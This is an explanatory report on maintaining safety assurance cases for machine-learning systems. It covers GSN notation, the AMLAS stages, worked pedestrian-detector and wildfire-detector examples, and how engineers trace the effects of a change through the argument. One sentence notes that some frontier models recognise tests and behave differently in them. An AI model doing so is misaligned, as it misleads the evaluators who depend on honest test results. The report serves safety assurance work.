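# Keeping safety assurance cases up to date as machine-learning methods change

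## What is an assurance case, and why must it be kept current?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated context. Assurance cases for safety are called safety cases, and those for security are called security cases. Safety cases are common in nuclear power, aviation and railways, and makers of automated vehicles adopted them more recently. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are also increasingly interested in them.

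An assurance case holds for one system in one state. This is a problem for machine learning because developers often retrain a learned component, which means producing a new version of the model from new or changed data, with the same method or a different one. The argument relies on the data, the training run and the tests, so claims that were sound for the old version may no longer be sound for the new one.

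Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace safety cases to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following set design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules did not push developers to assess the safety of their own systems comprehensively. Under a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. Some critics argue that safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

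### The parts of a case

A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system that the case must support. Evidence is anything the developer offers to support a claim, such as a test result, analysis, proof or record. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A context element records a condition or assumption under which a claim holds, such as the operating area or the dataset version.

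Authors divide an assurance case into slightly different parts. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, list requirements, argument, evidence and context. Buhl, Sett and colleagues list objectives, arguments, evidence and scope, which are much the same.

The argument is the part that engineers most often neglect. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2012), the guideline to the car industry's functional safety standard ISO 26262, warns that a developer can present many pages of evidence without explaining how it relates to safety. Birch, Rivett and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Cases and Their Role in ISO 26262 Functional Safety Assessment*, give an example from an electric car. The hazard is unintended acceleration during a slow manoeuvre among pedestrians. The safety goal is that acceleration shall not exceed what the driver demands by more than 1.5 m/s² for longer than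 one second. A company would normally have test reports showing that the car meets this goal, but the industry does not typically write down why meeting it makes the car safe enough. Here the reason is that below this threshold the driver can still stop before hitting anyone. If the safety case leaves that out, an assessor has to guess at the reasoning, and an engineer who later changes the brakes has no way of knowing that the safety goal depends on them.

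### Two ways of writing a case

Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) uses only the three parts in its name. Koopman (2021), a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a small example. The claim is that the system avoids pedestrians, the argument is that it detects them and manoeuvres to avoid them, and the evidence is tests, analyses and simulations. To manage complexity, Koopman splits the claim into three smaller ones, each with its own evidence: the vehicle detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre.

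The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a diagram language with more kinds of box. Researchers at the University of York began developing it in the early 1990s, and its users now maintain it through a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body. In the SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a claim is a "goal", drawn as a rectangle. A "strategy", drawn as a parallelogram, describes the reasoning that leads from a goal to the smaller goals beneath it. A "solution", drawn as a circle, refers to an item of evidence. Three other elements hold context, assumptions and justifications. Solid-headed arrows run from a goal to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows run to its context. Loops are forbidden, so no goal can support itself, even indirectly.

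The table shows an eight-element GSN argument for a vehicle's camera-based pedestrian detector. It is an illustration with invented figures and is far smaller than a real case.

| Label | Element | Text | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Goal | The detector recognises pedestrians reliably enough and early enough for the vehicle to stop | Top |
| C1 | Context | City streets in daylight, at up to 30 km/h | Context of G1 |
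| S1 | Strategy | Argue separately about recognition and about delay | Supports G1 |
| G2 | Goal | The detector recognises at least 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians before they are within 25 metres | Under S1 |
| G3 | Goal | Each recognition reaches the brake controller within 0.2 seconds | Under S1 |
| A1 | Assumption | Pedestrians in the test images resemble those in the operating area | Assumption of G2 |
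| Sn1 | Solution | Test results for model version 3 on dataset version 5 | Supports G2 |
| Sn2 | Solution | Timing measurements on the vehicle's computer | Supports G3 |

The author draws G2 and G3 under G1 to assert that the two together are enough to establish it. A reviewer might well disagree, because nothing in the eight boxes shows that a vehicle travelling at 30 km/h can stop within 25 metres on a wet road. The author would have to add a goal about braking, or at least an assumption. SCSC states explicitly that using GSN does not make an argument true. GSN helps readers see what they are being asked to accept and where to object.

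Context and assumptions sit beside a single element in the diagram, but under the notation's rules they apply to the whole argument beneath that element. If the operator starts driving at night, C1 no longer holds, and every box below G1 comes into question, including test results that have not changed.

In an assurance case, an argument pattern is a reusable structure with blanks to fill in for a particular system. An argument module is a part of the case with a stated interface, which people can review and change separately. A contract records what one module or component guarantees and what it assumes about the others. A defeater is a recorded reason, such as the missing step about wet roads, for doubting a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.

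### Who writes, reviews and relies on a case

The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case, and someone else then has to accept it. Kelly and McDermid describe the operators as the case's owners, responsible for producing it and for maintaining it as long as the system is in use.

British law once required this division of labour on the railways. Under the UK Government's *Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994*, a company could not run trains on another company's track until whoever controlled the track had accepted its safety case. The track controller's own case went to the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator. Arrangements for cars are looser. Under ISO 26262, the vehicle manufacturer appoints the people who carry out the full safety assessment. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without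 human supervision, calls for a self-audit and an independent assessment. According to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, the independent assessor may be an employee of the company, although Koopman encourages companies to use an outside firm. The assessment does not lead to a special certificate, and the public may never learn that it took place.

For frontier models, the roles are still mostly proposals. Buhl, Sett and colleagues propose that the developer write the case, an independent third party review it, and a board of directors or a regulator make a decision based on it. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, describes a process for the UK AI Security Institute in which the writer sends the case to a red team, which looks for weak points. The red team either returns it with criticism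 or passes it on to the decision-maker, who can also send it back.

Their examples include people who consult the case long after that decision. When someone posts a jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards) on social media, the incident team may turn to the case from the model's release to judge whether the existing safeguards are enough. The case is only useful for this if it still describes the model and safeguards in use.

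### Predictions that operation tests

The first version of a safety case is normally written before the system has run, so it rests on estimates of how the equipment and its operators will behave. For this reason, Kelly and McDermid conclude that revision is almost inevitable, even if neither the system nor the regulations change. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) similarly contrasts the "world as imagined" with the "world as observed".

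In practice other things do change. Kelly and McDermid mention a new aviation rule that followed a thrust reverser deploying in flight on a Lauda Air aircraft, and operators wanting to run British Magnox nuclear reactors beyond their planned lifetime. A component may also fail more often than the case predicted.

Their most telling example involves no change to the equipment. British trains had a buzzer in the cab to warn drivers of danger, and the safety argument depended on drivers heeding it, though perhaps nobody had written that down. A driver who hears the buzzer too often may learn to cancel it by reflex and carry on. The hardware then still matches the case and every test result still holds, but the argument fails because the driver no longer heeds the warning.

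Deliberate changes to a system can also undermine its assurance case. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat and Graydon, 2014) points out that evidence may stop supporting a claim because it reflects an old design or old assumptions about operation. The claim itself may stop making sense if it concerns a part that no longer exists. The template in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats the case as a "living document", which engineers update, review and re-issue after each design change. It also recommends that developers weigh the risk of updating the system against the risk of not updating it, since a known critical flaw may be more dangerous than a new version. A slow process for revising the case is thus itself a hazard if it delays a needed repair.

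### The duty to revise

The 1994 railway regulations required whoever had prepared a safety case to revise it "whenever it is appropriate" and to review all of it thoroughly at least every three years. A revision that would make the case materially different from the accepted version generally had to be accepted before it was made. Operators also had to follow the procedures in their case or face prosecution. The drafters evidently foresaw that a case could become outdated, because one defence was that following the procedures would not have served people's health and safety and that there had been too little time to revise the case.

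The UK Government revoked these rules in 2000, but its new regulations kept a duty to revise and, unless the regulator directed otherwise, the three-year review. In 2006, its *Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* replaced that scheme with one that requires main-line train operators to maintain a safety management system and hold a current safety certificate.

For road vehicles, the duties come from standards. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a literature review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima, finds the same two phases in ISO 26262 and UL 4600. Engineers first carry out a change impact analysis to identify which parts of the case a change may have made false or unsupported, and then they update the case. ISO 26262 covers only part of what the pedestrian detector needs, because it addresses hazards from malfunctions and leaves out nominal performance. It therefore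 offers little help when the detector runs exactly as designed and still fails to recognise someone in an unusual coat.

UL 4600 is broader and newer. Its first edition came out in 2020, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) dates the third to March 2023. A change to the design or the intended operating environment triggers maintenance of the case. Developers must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can reveal a violated claim once the product is in use. According to *ANSI/UL 4600 Basics* (2020), these indicators address whether the system behaves safely, whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, and whether field data look as expected. Developers' duty to revise the safety case therefore also applies when nobody has changed anything on purpose, as in the ignored buzzer example.

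Critics have long said that all such rules require revision without explaining how to do it. Kelly and McDermid criticised the railway regulations and British defence standards on this point, drawing on published work and conversations with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce. A single change can spread through a case, which they call a ripple effect, and engineers had to find the consequences in badly structured text. How well they updated the case depended largely on how well they had understood it. Birch and colleagues found that ISO 26262 lacked practical guidance even on developing and reviewing the argument. Cârlan and colleagues searched publications from 2000 to 2020 and found that no standard in any domain offered concrete techniques for maintaining a case, and that engineers in industry still did the work by hand, slowly and with errors.

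Some of these omissions are deliberate. In UL Standards & Engagement's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023), Koopman explains that UL 4600 sets goals where older standards prescribed solutions, and a goal-based standard naturally leaves the choice of method to the developer. That is a fair reason not to impose one technique, but it is little help to an engineer who has a new model version and several hundred boxes in the assurance case to check.

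### Current, reviewable and correct

A case is current if it refers to the system, the evidence and the operating conditions as they are now. It is reviewable if a competent reader can follow and challenge the argument in the time available, and correct if its claims are true. A case can have any one of these properties without the others.

Suppose the developer retrains the pedestrian detector and installs version 4, which happens to recognise pedestrians just as well as version 3. All the claims in the diagram remain true, and its eight boxes are as easy to read as before, but Sn1 still refers to tests of version 3. The case is still correct and reviewable, but it is out of date and does not show that version 4 is safe enough.

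The developer now repeats the tests and updates Sn1. This makes the case current, but if the vehicle's route passes a hospital and the test images include hardly any wheelchair users, A1 is still false and G2 may be too. A tidy diagram with matching version numbers can make such errors harder to suspect, which is close to what critics of safety cases mean by false assurance. The developer could also answer every doubt by adding another branch of argument. The case could then be current and true throughout but contain thousands of boxes, too many for any reviewer to read in full.

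A remedy for one of these failings may not fix another. Jaradat and Graydon propose labelling each item of evidence with the versions of the inputs that produced it, so that a program can flag stale results. Such a program would have flagged Sn1 at once, but it could not have found the fault in A1, because no version number shows that wheelchair users are missing.

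## Why do cases for learned systems grow large and go out of date quickly?

Engineers write conventional software for a brake controller from a specification of what the controller must do with each input. Nobody can write such a specification for recognising pedestrians, so developers collect labelled images and use a training procedure to find a function that reproduces the labels. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) treats the dataset as an encoding of the component's specification. The safety case therefore has to justify the dataset as well as the training, the tests and the installation in the vehicle. Each adds material to the case, and a change to any of them can put the case out of date.

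### Why there is more to argue

*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) identifies three assumptions behind established methods for assuring software: engineers can break requirements down until each one matches a piece of the implementation, people can read and analyse the finished program, and coverage measures, such as the share of lines the tests execute, show whether the testing was thorough enough. All three fail for a neural network. For example, a test suite could run every line of the code around the network without ever including a person in a wheelchair.

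People who write safety cases have to fill these gaps with further argument. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) sets out a pattern with one main claim, that the model meets its safety requirements in its operating context. That claim relies on six things that could be questioned: the description of the operating environment, the requirements, the model, the development data, the test data and the verification results. Each needs a supporting argument, and these arguments divide further. For example, the data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and the writer has to support each property separately.

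In one example, a developer argues that a set of medical scans is complete because it includes all four models of MRI machine in use in UK hospitals. The claim takes one line, but somebody has to find out which machines the hospitals use. The claim also becomes false as soon as a hospital buys a fifth model, even if the software hasn't changed.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed these patterns into AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published it in 2021 as *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. AMLAS combines GSN argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence they need. The 2025 version has 18 activities and 36 artefacts, which include documents, datasets and the model. Developers work through six stages and return to earlier ones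 when a result requires it.

| Stage | What the developer argues | Artefacts that the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that system engineers have allocated to it | 7: system safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and component; allocated requirements; argument pattern; completed argument |
| 2. Requirements | The measurable requirements on the model preserve the intent of the allocated ones | 4: requirements on the model; validation results; pattern; argument |
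| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | 9: data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; generation log; validation results; pattern; argument |
| 4. Training | The model and the way the team developed it are adequate | 5: development log; model; internal test results; pattern; argument |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development | 4: verification results; justification of the verification data; pattern; argument |
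| 6. Deployment | The model still meets the system's safety requirements once installed | 7: log of assumptions; platform specification; validation report; integration test plan and results; pattern; argument |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a detector for road signs. The system engineers require it to detect any stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, to report a non-existent stop sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. In stage 2, the developers translate these into a single requirement that the model score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, a common measure that combines missed, spurious and misplaced detections. They then have to justify that a model with this score would meet all three of the engineers' requirements.

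The score must also hold under varying rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and obstruction of the view. Each of these six factors has three or four levels, giving 1,728 combinations, and the data requirements include samples of every viable one. In the example, the images come from Germany, so someone has to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Heavy rain is too rare in the data, so the team adds synthetic images. In stage 6, the vehicle's small computer stores the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) at lower precision, so the developers repeat the verification on that hardware. The case has to include each of these decisions and the reason for it.

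### How large the published cases are

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. SMIRK combines a radar with a camera and YOLOv5, a widely used neural network for detecting objects. It cannot steer, and it operates only on rural roads. The case for the learned component nevertheless has 33 numbered claims and 34 artefacts, the number in AMLAS at the time. The annotated dataset is 185 gigabytes, and the article presenting the case is about 75 pages long, including its discussion and references.

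SMIRK has one top-level requirement, which is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team turned this into two requirements on the learned component, one about failing to detect pedestrians and one about braking for pedestrians who aren't there. From these it derived six performance requirements and others on robustness and data. Borg and colleagues conclude that a safety case is large even for a minimal operating area.

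The wildfire case by Hawkins and colleagues is shorter, at 21 pages. It concerns a neural network meant to run on small satellites and send fire alerts to the ground. The team began with four system safety requirements and derived four requirements on the model and ten on the data. The case covers only the detector, and a wider one would also have to address the satellites, the radio links and the fire service's response. The team had not yet put the detector into orbit, so its evidence about deployment came from simulations.

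Both diagrams are reasonably easy to read, and most of the bulk is in the material behind them. For example, a reviewer who doubts SMIRK's claim about test results has to study performance on nine subsets of the images and then ask whether the images themselves are adequate. Both cases are research demonstrations of a single component, so they are weak evidence of how large a commercial case for a whole vehicle would be. Companies have reasons not to publish theirs. Borg and colleagues found their industrial partners so wary of liability that the project largely removed records of which partner had contributed what.

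### Why the evidence expires

Retraining can change all of a network's weights. Version 4 of the pedestrian detector may therefore fail on an image that version 3 handled correctly, even if the new training data concerned something else. Training is also partly random, so Paterson and colleagues treat every trained model as distinct. Each test result applies to one particular set of weights, and a developer who keeps no record of versions cannot tell which. Picardi and colleagues noted in 2020 that version control, which is routine in conventional software, was missing from most machine-learning projects.

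Test results can change in unexpected places even when nobody retrains the main model. SMIRK's pedestrian detector produced 0.21 false positives per 100 images within 80 metres, against a limit of 0.1. Adding a second network to reject objects unlike those in the training data cut the figure to 0.015. But this network also rejected some real pedestrians, which raised the share missed within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The system still passed because the limit was 7%, but an engineer who repeated only the false-positive test would not have seen the increase.

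Many claims also rest on the same data, so a fault in that data can undermine several claims at once, and a test set from the same source may not reveal it. The wildfire team took its training data and its main internal test set from one collection of satellite images of South America from 2018. The labels came from automatic rules, which the team knew could mistake intense heat in cities for fire. The internal tests found no false positives in 1,000 image tiles. People from another organisation then gathered verification images from other parts of the world, and the model failed on every urban image, with many false detections in each. The requirements had included urban land, but Hawkins and colleagues concluded that the case must now record urban areas as a limit on the detector's use.

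In these examples the developer decides when the model changes, but many applications now depend on language models that another company runs. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that suppliers may update these models without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration that the case describes, and may not know that the evidence is out of date.

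Agents, systems that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, can change without any update to the model. According to *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), their behaviour may depend on prompts, retrieved documents, available tools, past interactions and the state of outside systems. An operator who gives an agent one more tool has changed the system the case covers. Agents also write code and tests, sometimes faster than people can review them. A case may therefore have to cover code that does not yet exist, and the agent under assessment may produce some of the evidence.

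### Three kinds of change

The work a change causes depends on which parts of the assurance case it invalidates. New data with the same method mainly invalidates evidence. If the developer of the pedestrian detector adds images of wheelchair users to the training set and retrains the same network, the structure of the argument stays the same, but the claim about recognition (G2) needs new test results to replace Sn1. The timing measurements (Sn2) probably still hold because the network is the same size, though someone should confirm this.

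The assumption about the test images (A1) remains false unless the developer also adds wheelchair users to the test set. After that change, the scores of versions 3 and 4 are no longer directly comparable until the developer has tested both versions on the new set. Transfer assurance deals with how much of the old evidence can still count towards the new version.

A new method for the same task can damage the argument itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) predicts that an update that keeps a component's interface contract will need only local re-assurance, whereas a changed boundary between components may invalidate several later claims. If a new type of detector still sends the brake controller the position of each pedestrian, all three goals in the diagram still apply. But the developer needs new evidence for both recognition and delay,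 and new reasons for choosing this type of network.

More of the safety case becomes invalid if the developer replaces the detector and the controller with one network that turns camera images directly into driving commands. The vehicle then has no separate recognition result to send to a brake controller, so the claim about the delay of that result (G3) no longer applies, and the strategy (S1) divides the argument at a point that no longer exists in the vehicle. Existing safeguards may also stop working. For example, SMIRK's second network examines the part of the image inside the detector's box, so it would have no input if the replacement drew no boxes.

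The template may not fit the new method either. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and its main scope excludes generative models such as large language models. Researchers are developing patterns for newer designs. For example, *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) covers vision-language-action models, which combine images and language to choose driving actions.

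The remaining kind of change is a discovery that an evaluation does not measure what people thought it did. The evidence then no longer supports the claim, even though the system has not changed. For example, G2 requires the detector to recognise a person before they are within 25 metres. Suppose an engineer finds that the pedestrian test counted a person as recognised even if the detector first noticed them at 10 metres. Sn1 is still an accurate record of how version 3 performed on the test, but it does not support G2. The results for versions 1 and 2 have the same flaw, and retraining the model would not fix it.

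The wildfire team had a problem of this sort. It had planned to check the detector against alerts from FIRMS, NASA's fire information service, but the satellites had captured their images at different times, so the alerts were not a reliable standard. The team instead inspected the detections by eye and applied three sets of rules to ambiguous cases. It counted 0, 27 or 96 false positives in the same output, depending on how strict the rules were, so the detector met its limit of 52 a month under two sets of rules but not under the strictest. Hawkins and colleagues describe the strictest result as a marginal miss, although 96 is nearly twice the limit.

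Borg and colleagues had trouble with the meaning of "false positive". Their test compared the box that the network drew around a pedestrian with the correct box, and counted the detection as a false positive if the two overlapped too little. Detecting a distant child could therefore count as a false positive even though braking would have been right. A reader who took the false-positive figure as a count of needless braking would misunderstand the evidence.

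Some gaps in an evaluation appear only once the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer whose deployment revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The system could classify a case correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, and a test that counted only correct classifications would have missed this error. The problem is wider for frontier models because some can recognise tests and behave differently in them. A single discovery of this behaviour may cast doubt on many results.

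### Do learned systems really differ in kind?

Lee and colleagues contrast AI systems, which change continuously, with aircraft software, which developers freeze after certification. This comparison makes conventional software seem more stable than it is. Developers of phone apps, web services and cars also release frequent updates, and suppliers change the libraries these products depend on. The ripple effects that Kelly and McDermid described arose in cases for systems without machine learning.

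Those who see a difference in kind concede part of this. Dykstra accepts that large software systems have long exceeded any one person's understanding, and that security teams often defend programs they did not write and cannot fully inspect. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilistic risks, human operators and gradual drift in operation. They argue that the difference lies in where and when uncertainty arises. Their argument draws on a review of 112 studies, but they do not measure whether safety cases for AI systems go out of date sooner than others. The worked examples do not settle this either, because Hawkins and colleagues left the effect of updates to future work.

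Some of the supposed differences between learned and conventional systems come from how people run them. A trained network that nobody alters is as fixed as any other program. The developer of the pedestrian detector can keep version 3 in use until the evidence for version 4 is ready. A company that relies on a supplier's model may not be able to keep the old version, but the same is true of a company that relies on a supplier's conventional online service.

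It is harder to work out what an update has changed in a learned system than in a conventional program. An engineer who alters ten lines of a conventional program can compare the two versions, find the other parts that use those lines, and argue that the rest behaves as before. That argument sometimes fails because programs contain subtle interactions, but it gives the engineer somewhere to start. An engineer who compares the weights in versions 3 and 4 of the detector learns very little about which pedestrians the new version will miss.

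Training data makes this harder. A developer of conventional software can check a changed program against an unchanged specification, but adding training images for a learned component changes both the description of the task and the component's behaviour. The written requirements still set an acceptable error rate, but they do not define what a pedestrian looks like in every situation. An independent test set helps if it includes the situations that matter.

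A retrained pedestrian detector may make new mistakes, but it still outputs positions in an image, so the claims in the existing safety case will usually cover the right subjects. Developers of general-purpose models, however, often discover what a new version can do only after training it. They may find a dangerous ability that no claim in the old case covers and that repeating the old tests would not reveal.

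## How is the effect of one change traced through the argument?

When a developer replaces version 3 of the pedestrian detector with version 4, somebody has to decide which boxes in the assurance case to reopen. Reopening all of them takes too long in a large case, and reopening only those that mention version 3 misses the claims that depend on those boxes. In 2001 Kelly and McDermid published a method for deciding, and later researchers have built on it. They wanted to replace a practice in which engineers overlooked changes that seemed harmless and did not justify how much of the case they revised.

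### Damage and recovery

Engineers who manage a complex product record its configuration, meaning all its parts and how they relate at a given time. Kelly and McDermid treat the safety argument the same way. Each box in a GSN diagram is a configuration item, and each arrow is a relationship between two items. When something changes in the real world, the engineer marks the change on a particular box and follows the arrows to see where to look next.

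The method has a damage phase (steps 1 to 3), in which engineers find out what the change may have undermined, and a recovery phase (steps 4 and 5), in which they repair the argument.

1. Recognise that something has happened that could challenge the case. This requires routine monitoring, because some challenges are easy to miss.
2. Express the challenge in terms of the diagram by putting a cross on each box it directly affects.
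3. Follow the arrows from those boxes to find the other claims that may be affected.
4. Decide how to repair the argument.
5. Make the repair, starting with the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

In step 2, the cross always goes on a requirement, an item of evidence or a context element, because these are the parts of the argument that depend directly on the outside world. For example, a new aviation rule challenges a requirement, a component that fails more often than predicted challenges evidence, and a train driver who ignores the buzzer challenges the context.

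For step 4, Kelly and McDermid suggest asking whether the engineers can weaken the requirement, restrict the context or find more evidence. The wildfire team restricted the context when it recorded urban areas as a limit on its detector's use. Engineers can also change the design, but a repair can undermine another claim. A second camera, for example, might restore the claim about recognition but slow the computer enough to undermine the claim about delay. The engineers therefore go back to step 2 with each proposed repair and may need several rounds.

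### How a challenge spreads

When a goal, strategy or solution changes, it may no longer support what is above it, be supported by what is below it, or fit its context. Suppose the developer of the pedestrian detector tightens G2 from 999 in every 1,000 pedestrians to 9,999 in every 10,000. G2 now supports the top goal better, but the test results in Sn1 may be too weak to support G2.

A change to a context element, such as the switch to night driving, affects every box beneath it because those boxes inherit the context without repeating it. G2 keeps the same wording at night, but it becomes a claim about recognising pedestrians in the dark, which tests on daylight images do not address. A false assumption near the top can undermine most of the case, while a flawed test result at the bottom mainly affects the chain of claims above it.

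These rules identify what a change might affect, and Kelly and McDermid describe them as pessimistic. An engineer who followed them without judgement could go from G2 up to G1 and down again to the timing claim, which is unrelated to the original problem. Their software, the Safety Argument Manager, therefore suggests possible effects, and the engineer chooses which to pursue. Kelly and McDermid found that engineers could apply the method by hand only to trivial examples.

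GSN's arrows also leave out links between items of evidence, even though one safety analysis often uses the results of another. Engineers have to trace these links before they turn to the diagram. Jaradat and Graydon suggest that a program could do this if each item of evidence listed its inputs, and those inputs listed theirs, but they had not built one.

### A flaw in a reactor's timing analysis

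Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the method on a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The safety case claims that the computer responds within 5 seconds. An analysis of the program code put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the longest response measured in tests was 2.4 seconds. After the case is accepted, the engineers discover a flaw in the analysis tool.

The engineers mark the analysis results with a cross. This casts doubt on the claim that the analysis found the slowest path through the code, then on the 2.7-second figure, and potentially on the 5-second claim. They can stop tracing there because the tests still support the 5-second claim with 2.6 seconds to spare. But the argument is now weaker, because the tests show only the slowest response that occurred during testing, whereas the analysis was meant to cover every path through the program.

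The engineers could accept the weaker argument, postpone the repair and combine it with others, or replace the analysis with a different kind of evidence. Kelly and McDermid consider it most effective to repeat the analysis with a corrected tool. The engineers first check whether this would affect anything else and find that it would not. However, the new analysis will still rely on an assumption about how long the processor takes to execute each instruction, so that assumption has to remain true.

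Suppose the new worst case is 2.9 seconds. The engineers work down the argument, leaving the 5-second claim unchanged, changing 2.7 to 2.9 in the claim below it, keeping the claim about the method of analysis, and replacing the reference to the old results.

### Margins, diverse evidence and "no impact"

One of two features that limited the damage in the reactor case was the safety margin, the gap between what the evidence shows and what the claim requires. Kelly and McDermid compare a margin to a car's crumple zone. If a hazard's probability must be below one in a million per year and is estimated to be below one in ten million, the estimate can rise tenfold before the claim fails.

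The other is diverse evidence, meaning separate items that could each support the claim alone. This helps only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. A developer might test the pedestrian detector on recorded images and again in a simulator, but if the simulator's pedestrians come from the same images, and those images include no wheelchair users, neither test will cover them. Diverse evidence also makes the case longer, so it takes more time to review.

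When engineers decide that a change does not affect a claim, Kelly and McDermid advise them to record the decision and the reason in the diagram. In the reactor case, the note might read "5-second claim still supported by tests (2.4 seconds)". Without it, a later engineer cannot tell whether anybody checked the claim. The note also shows that the claim depends more heavily on the tests until somebody repeats the analysis.

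A rail accident shows why people need to know the reason for a check. Jaradat (2015), in *Enhancing the Maintainability of Safety Cases Using Safety Contracts*, discusses the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction in London, which killed 35 people. Maintenance staff had installed new signal wiring without properly terminating the old wires, and did not fully understand why it was important to check the wires afterwards. The signalling system had no safety case, and Jaradat suggests that one explaining the check might have helped prevent the accident.

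### The cost of false alarms

The main weakness of tracing changes in this way is that it flags many unaffected claims. In an invented example, a case assumes that all the labels in a dataset are accurate, and 40 claims inherit this assumption. The team then discovers that the labels are wrong for images from one camera. It has to check all 40 claims, although only 5 rely on that camera. If checking a claim takes an hour and revising one takes six, the team spends 40 hours on checks and 30 on revisions. The 35 false alarms take up half of that time. They also create a safety risk, because an engineer who has dismissed twenty alarms in a row may dismiss the next one too quickly.

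*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) turns Kelly and McDermid's rules into an algorithm. The algorithm compares the old and new designs, follows links from the design to the safety case, and marks each element "revise", "recheck" or "reuse". The paper's example is a car's powered sliding door, which must not move when the car is travelling faster than 15 km/h. The door controller checks the speed, and a separate switch cuts the power if the controller doesn't.

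When the designers remove the switch, the algorithm marks the four goals that mention it "revise". It also marks a goal about the door controller "recheck", although nobody has altered the controller. This second mark is useful because the controller is now the only protection. ISO 26262 can allow lower integrity requirements for each of two independent safeguards, so the controller may now have to meet a stricter requirement.

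Kokaly and colleagues showed that their algorithm misses no affected elements, but it can flag unaffected ones. They propose six ways to reduce these false alarms and measure the benefit with a cost formula. In simplified form, the cost is

K_V × (number of revisions) + K_R × (number of rechecks),

where K_V and K_R are the costs of one revision and one recheck. One of their proposals is to link the design to individual terms in a claim instead of to the whole claim. Another is to ignore changes of a kind that cannot affect the claim. In the dataset example, the team could link each claim to the cameras it relies on, which would reduce the 40 alarms to 5. However, somebody has to maintain the extra links, and a missing link would hide a real problem.

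Later methods still need people to identify false alarms. In *Comprehensive Change Impact Analysis Applied to Advanced Automotive Systems*, Annable and colleagues (2024) use detailed links between a vehicle's design and its assurance case to trace the effects of a change. According to *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025), engineers using this approach inspect the results and remove the false alarms themselves.

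Automation can also reduce the work that false alarms create for engineers. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes ranking outdated evidence by the effort needed to regenerate it and its importance to safety. Programs would regenerate the evidence that takes little effort, and people would handle the complex or high-impact claims. A false alarm that triggers an automated test wastes computer time but does not tire an engineer.

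### What the 2021 review found

Cârlan and colleagues reviewed 65 papers from 2000 to 2020, identified 26 approaches to maintaining safety cases, and judged each approach on six criteria. The table shows how many approaches met each criterion and gives the ratings of three approaches: Kelly and McDermid's Safety Argument Manager (SAM), a sensitivity analysis called SANESAM, and Checkable Safety Cases, which compares the safety case with models of the system.

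| Criterion | Approaches that meet it, out of 26 | SAM | SANESAM | Checkable Safety Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically finds the elements a change affects directly | 23 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automatically follows the effect through the argument | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Produces no false alarms | 9 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates the impact in numbers | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Gives guidance on updating the case | 16 | Yes | No | Yes |
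| Has a software tool | 24 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No approach met all six criteria. Checkable Safety Cases met five, but two of the review's three authors helped to develop it. The reviewers relied on publications, some of which gave little detail, so the ratings do not show how the approaches would compare on the same case.

The review's first finding is that most approaches are too pessimistic. The nine that supposedly produce no false alarms include three that avoid tracing changes by regenerating all or part of the case from a template. The reviewers themselves criticise one of these for regenerating the argument after every change, even when the change does not matter. The other six handle only narrow types of change or system.

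The second finding is that only two approaches estimate the size of an impact. SANESAM calculates changes in failure probabilities, and Dynamic Safety Cases estimates changes in confidence but does not explain in detail how.

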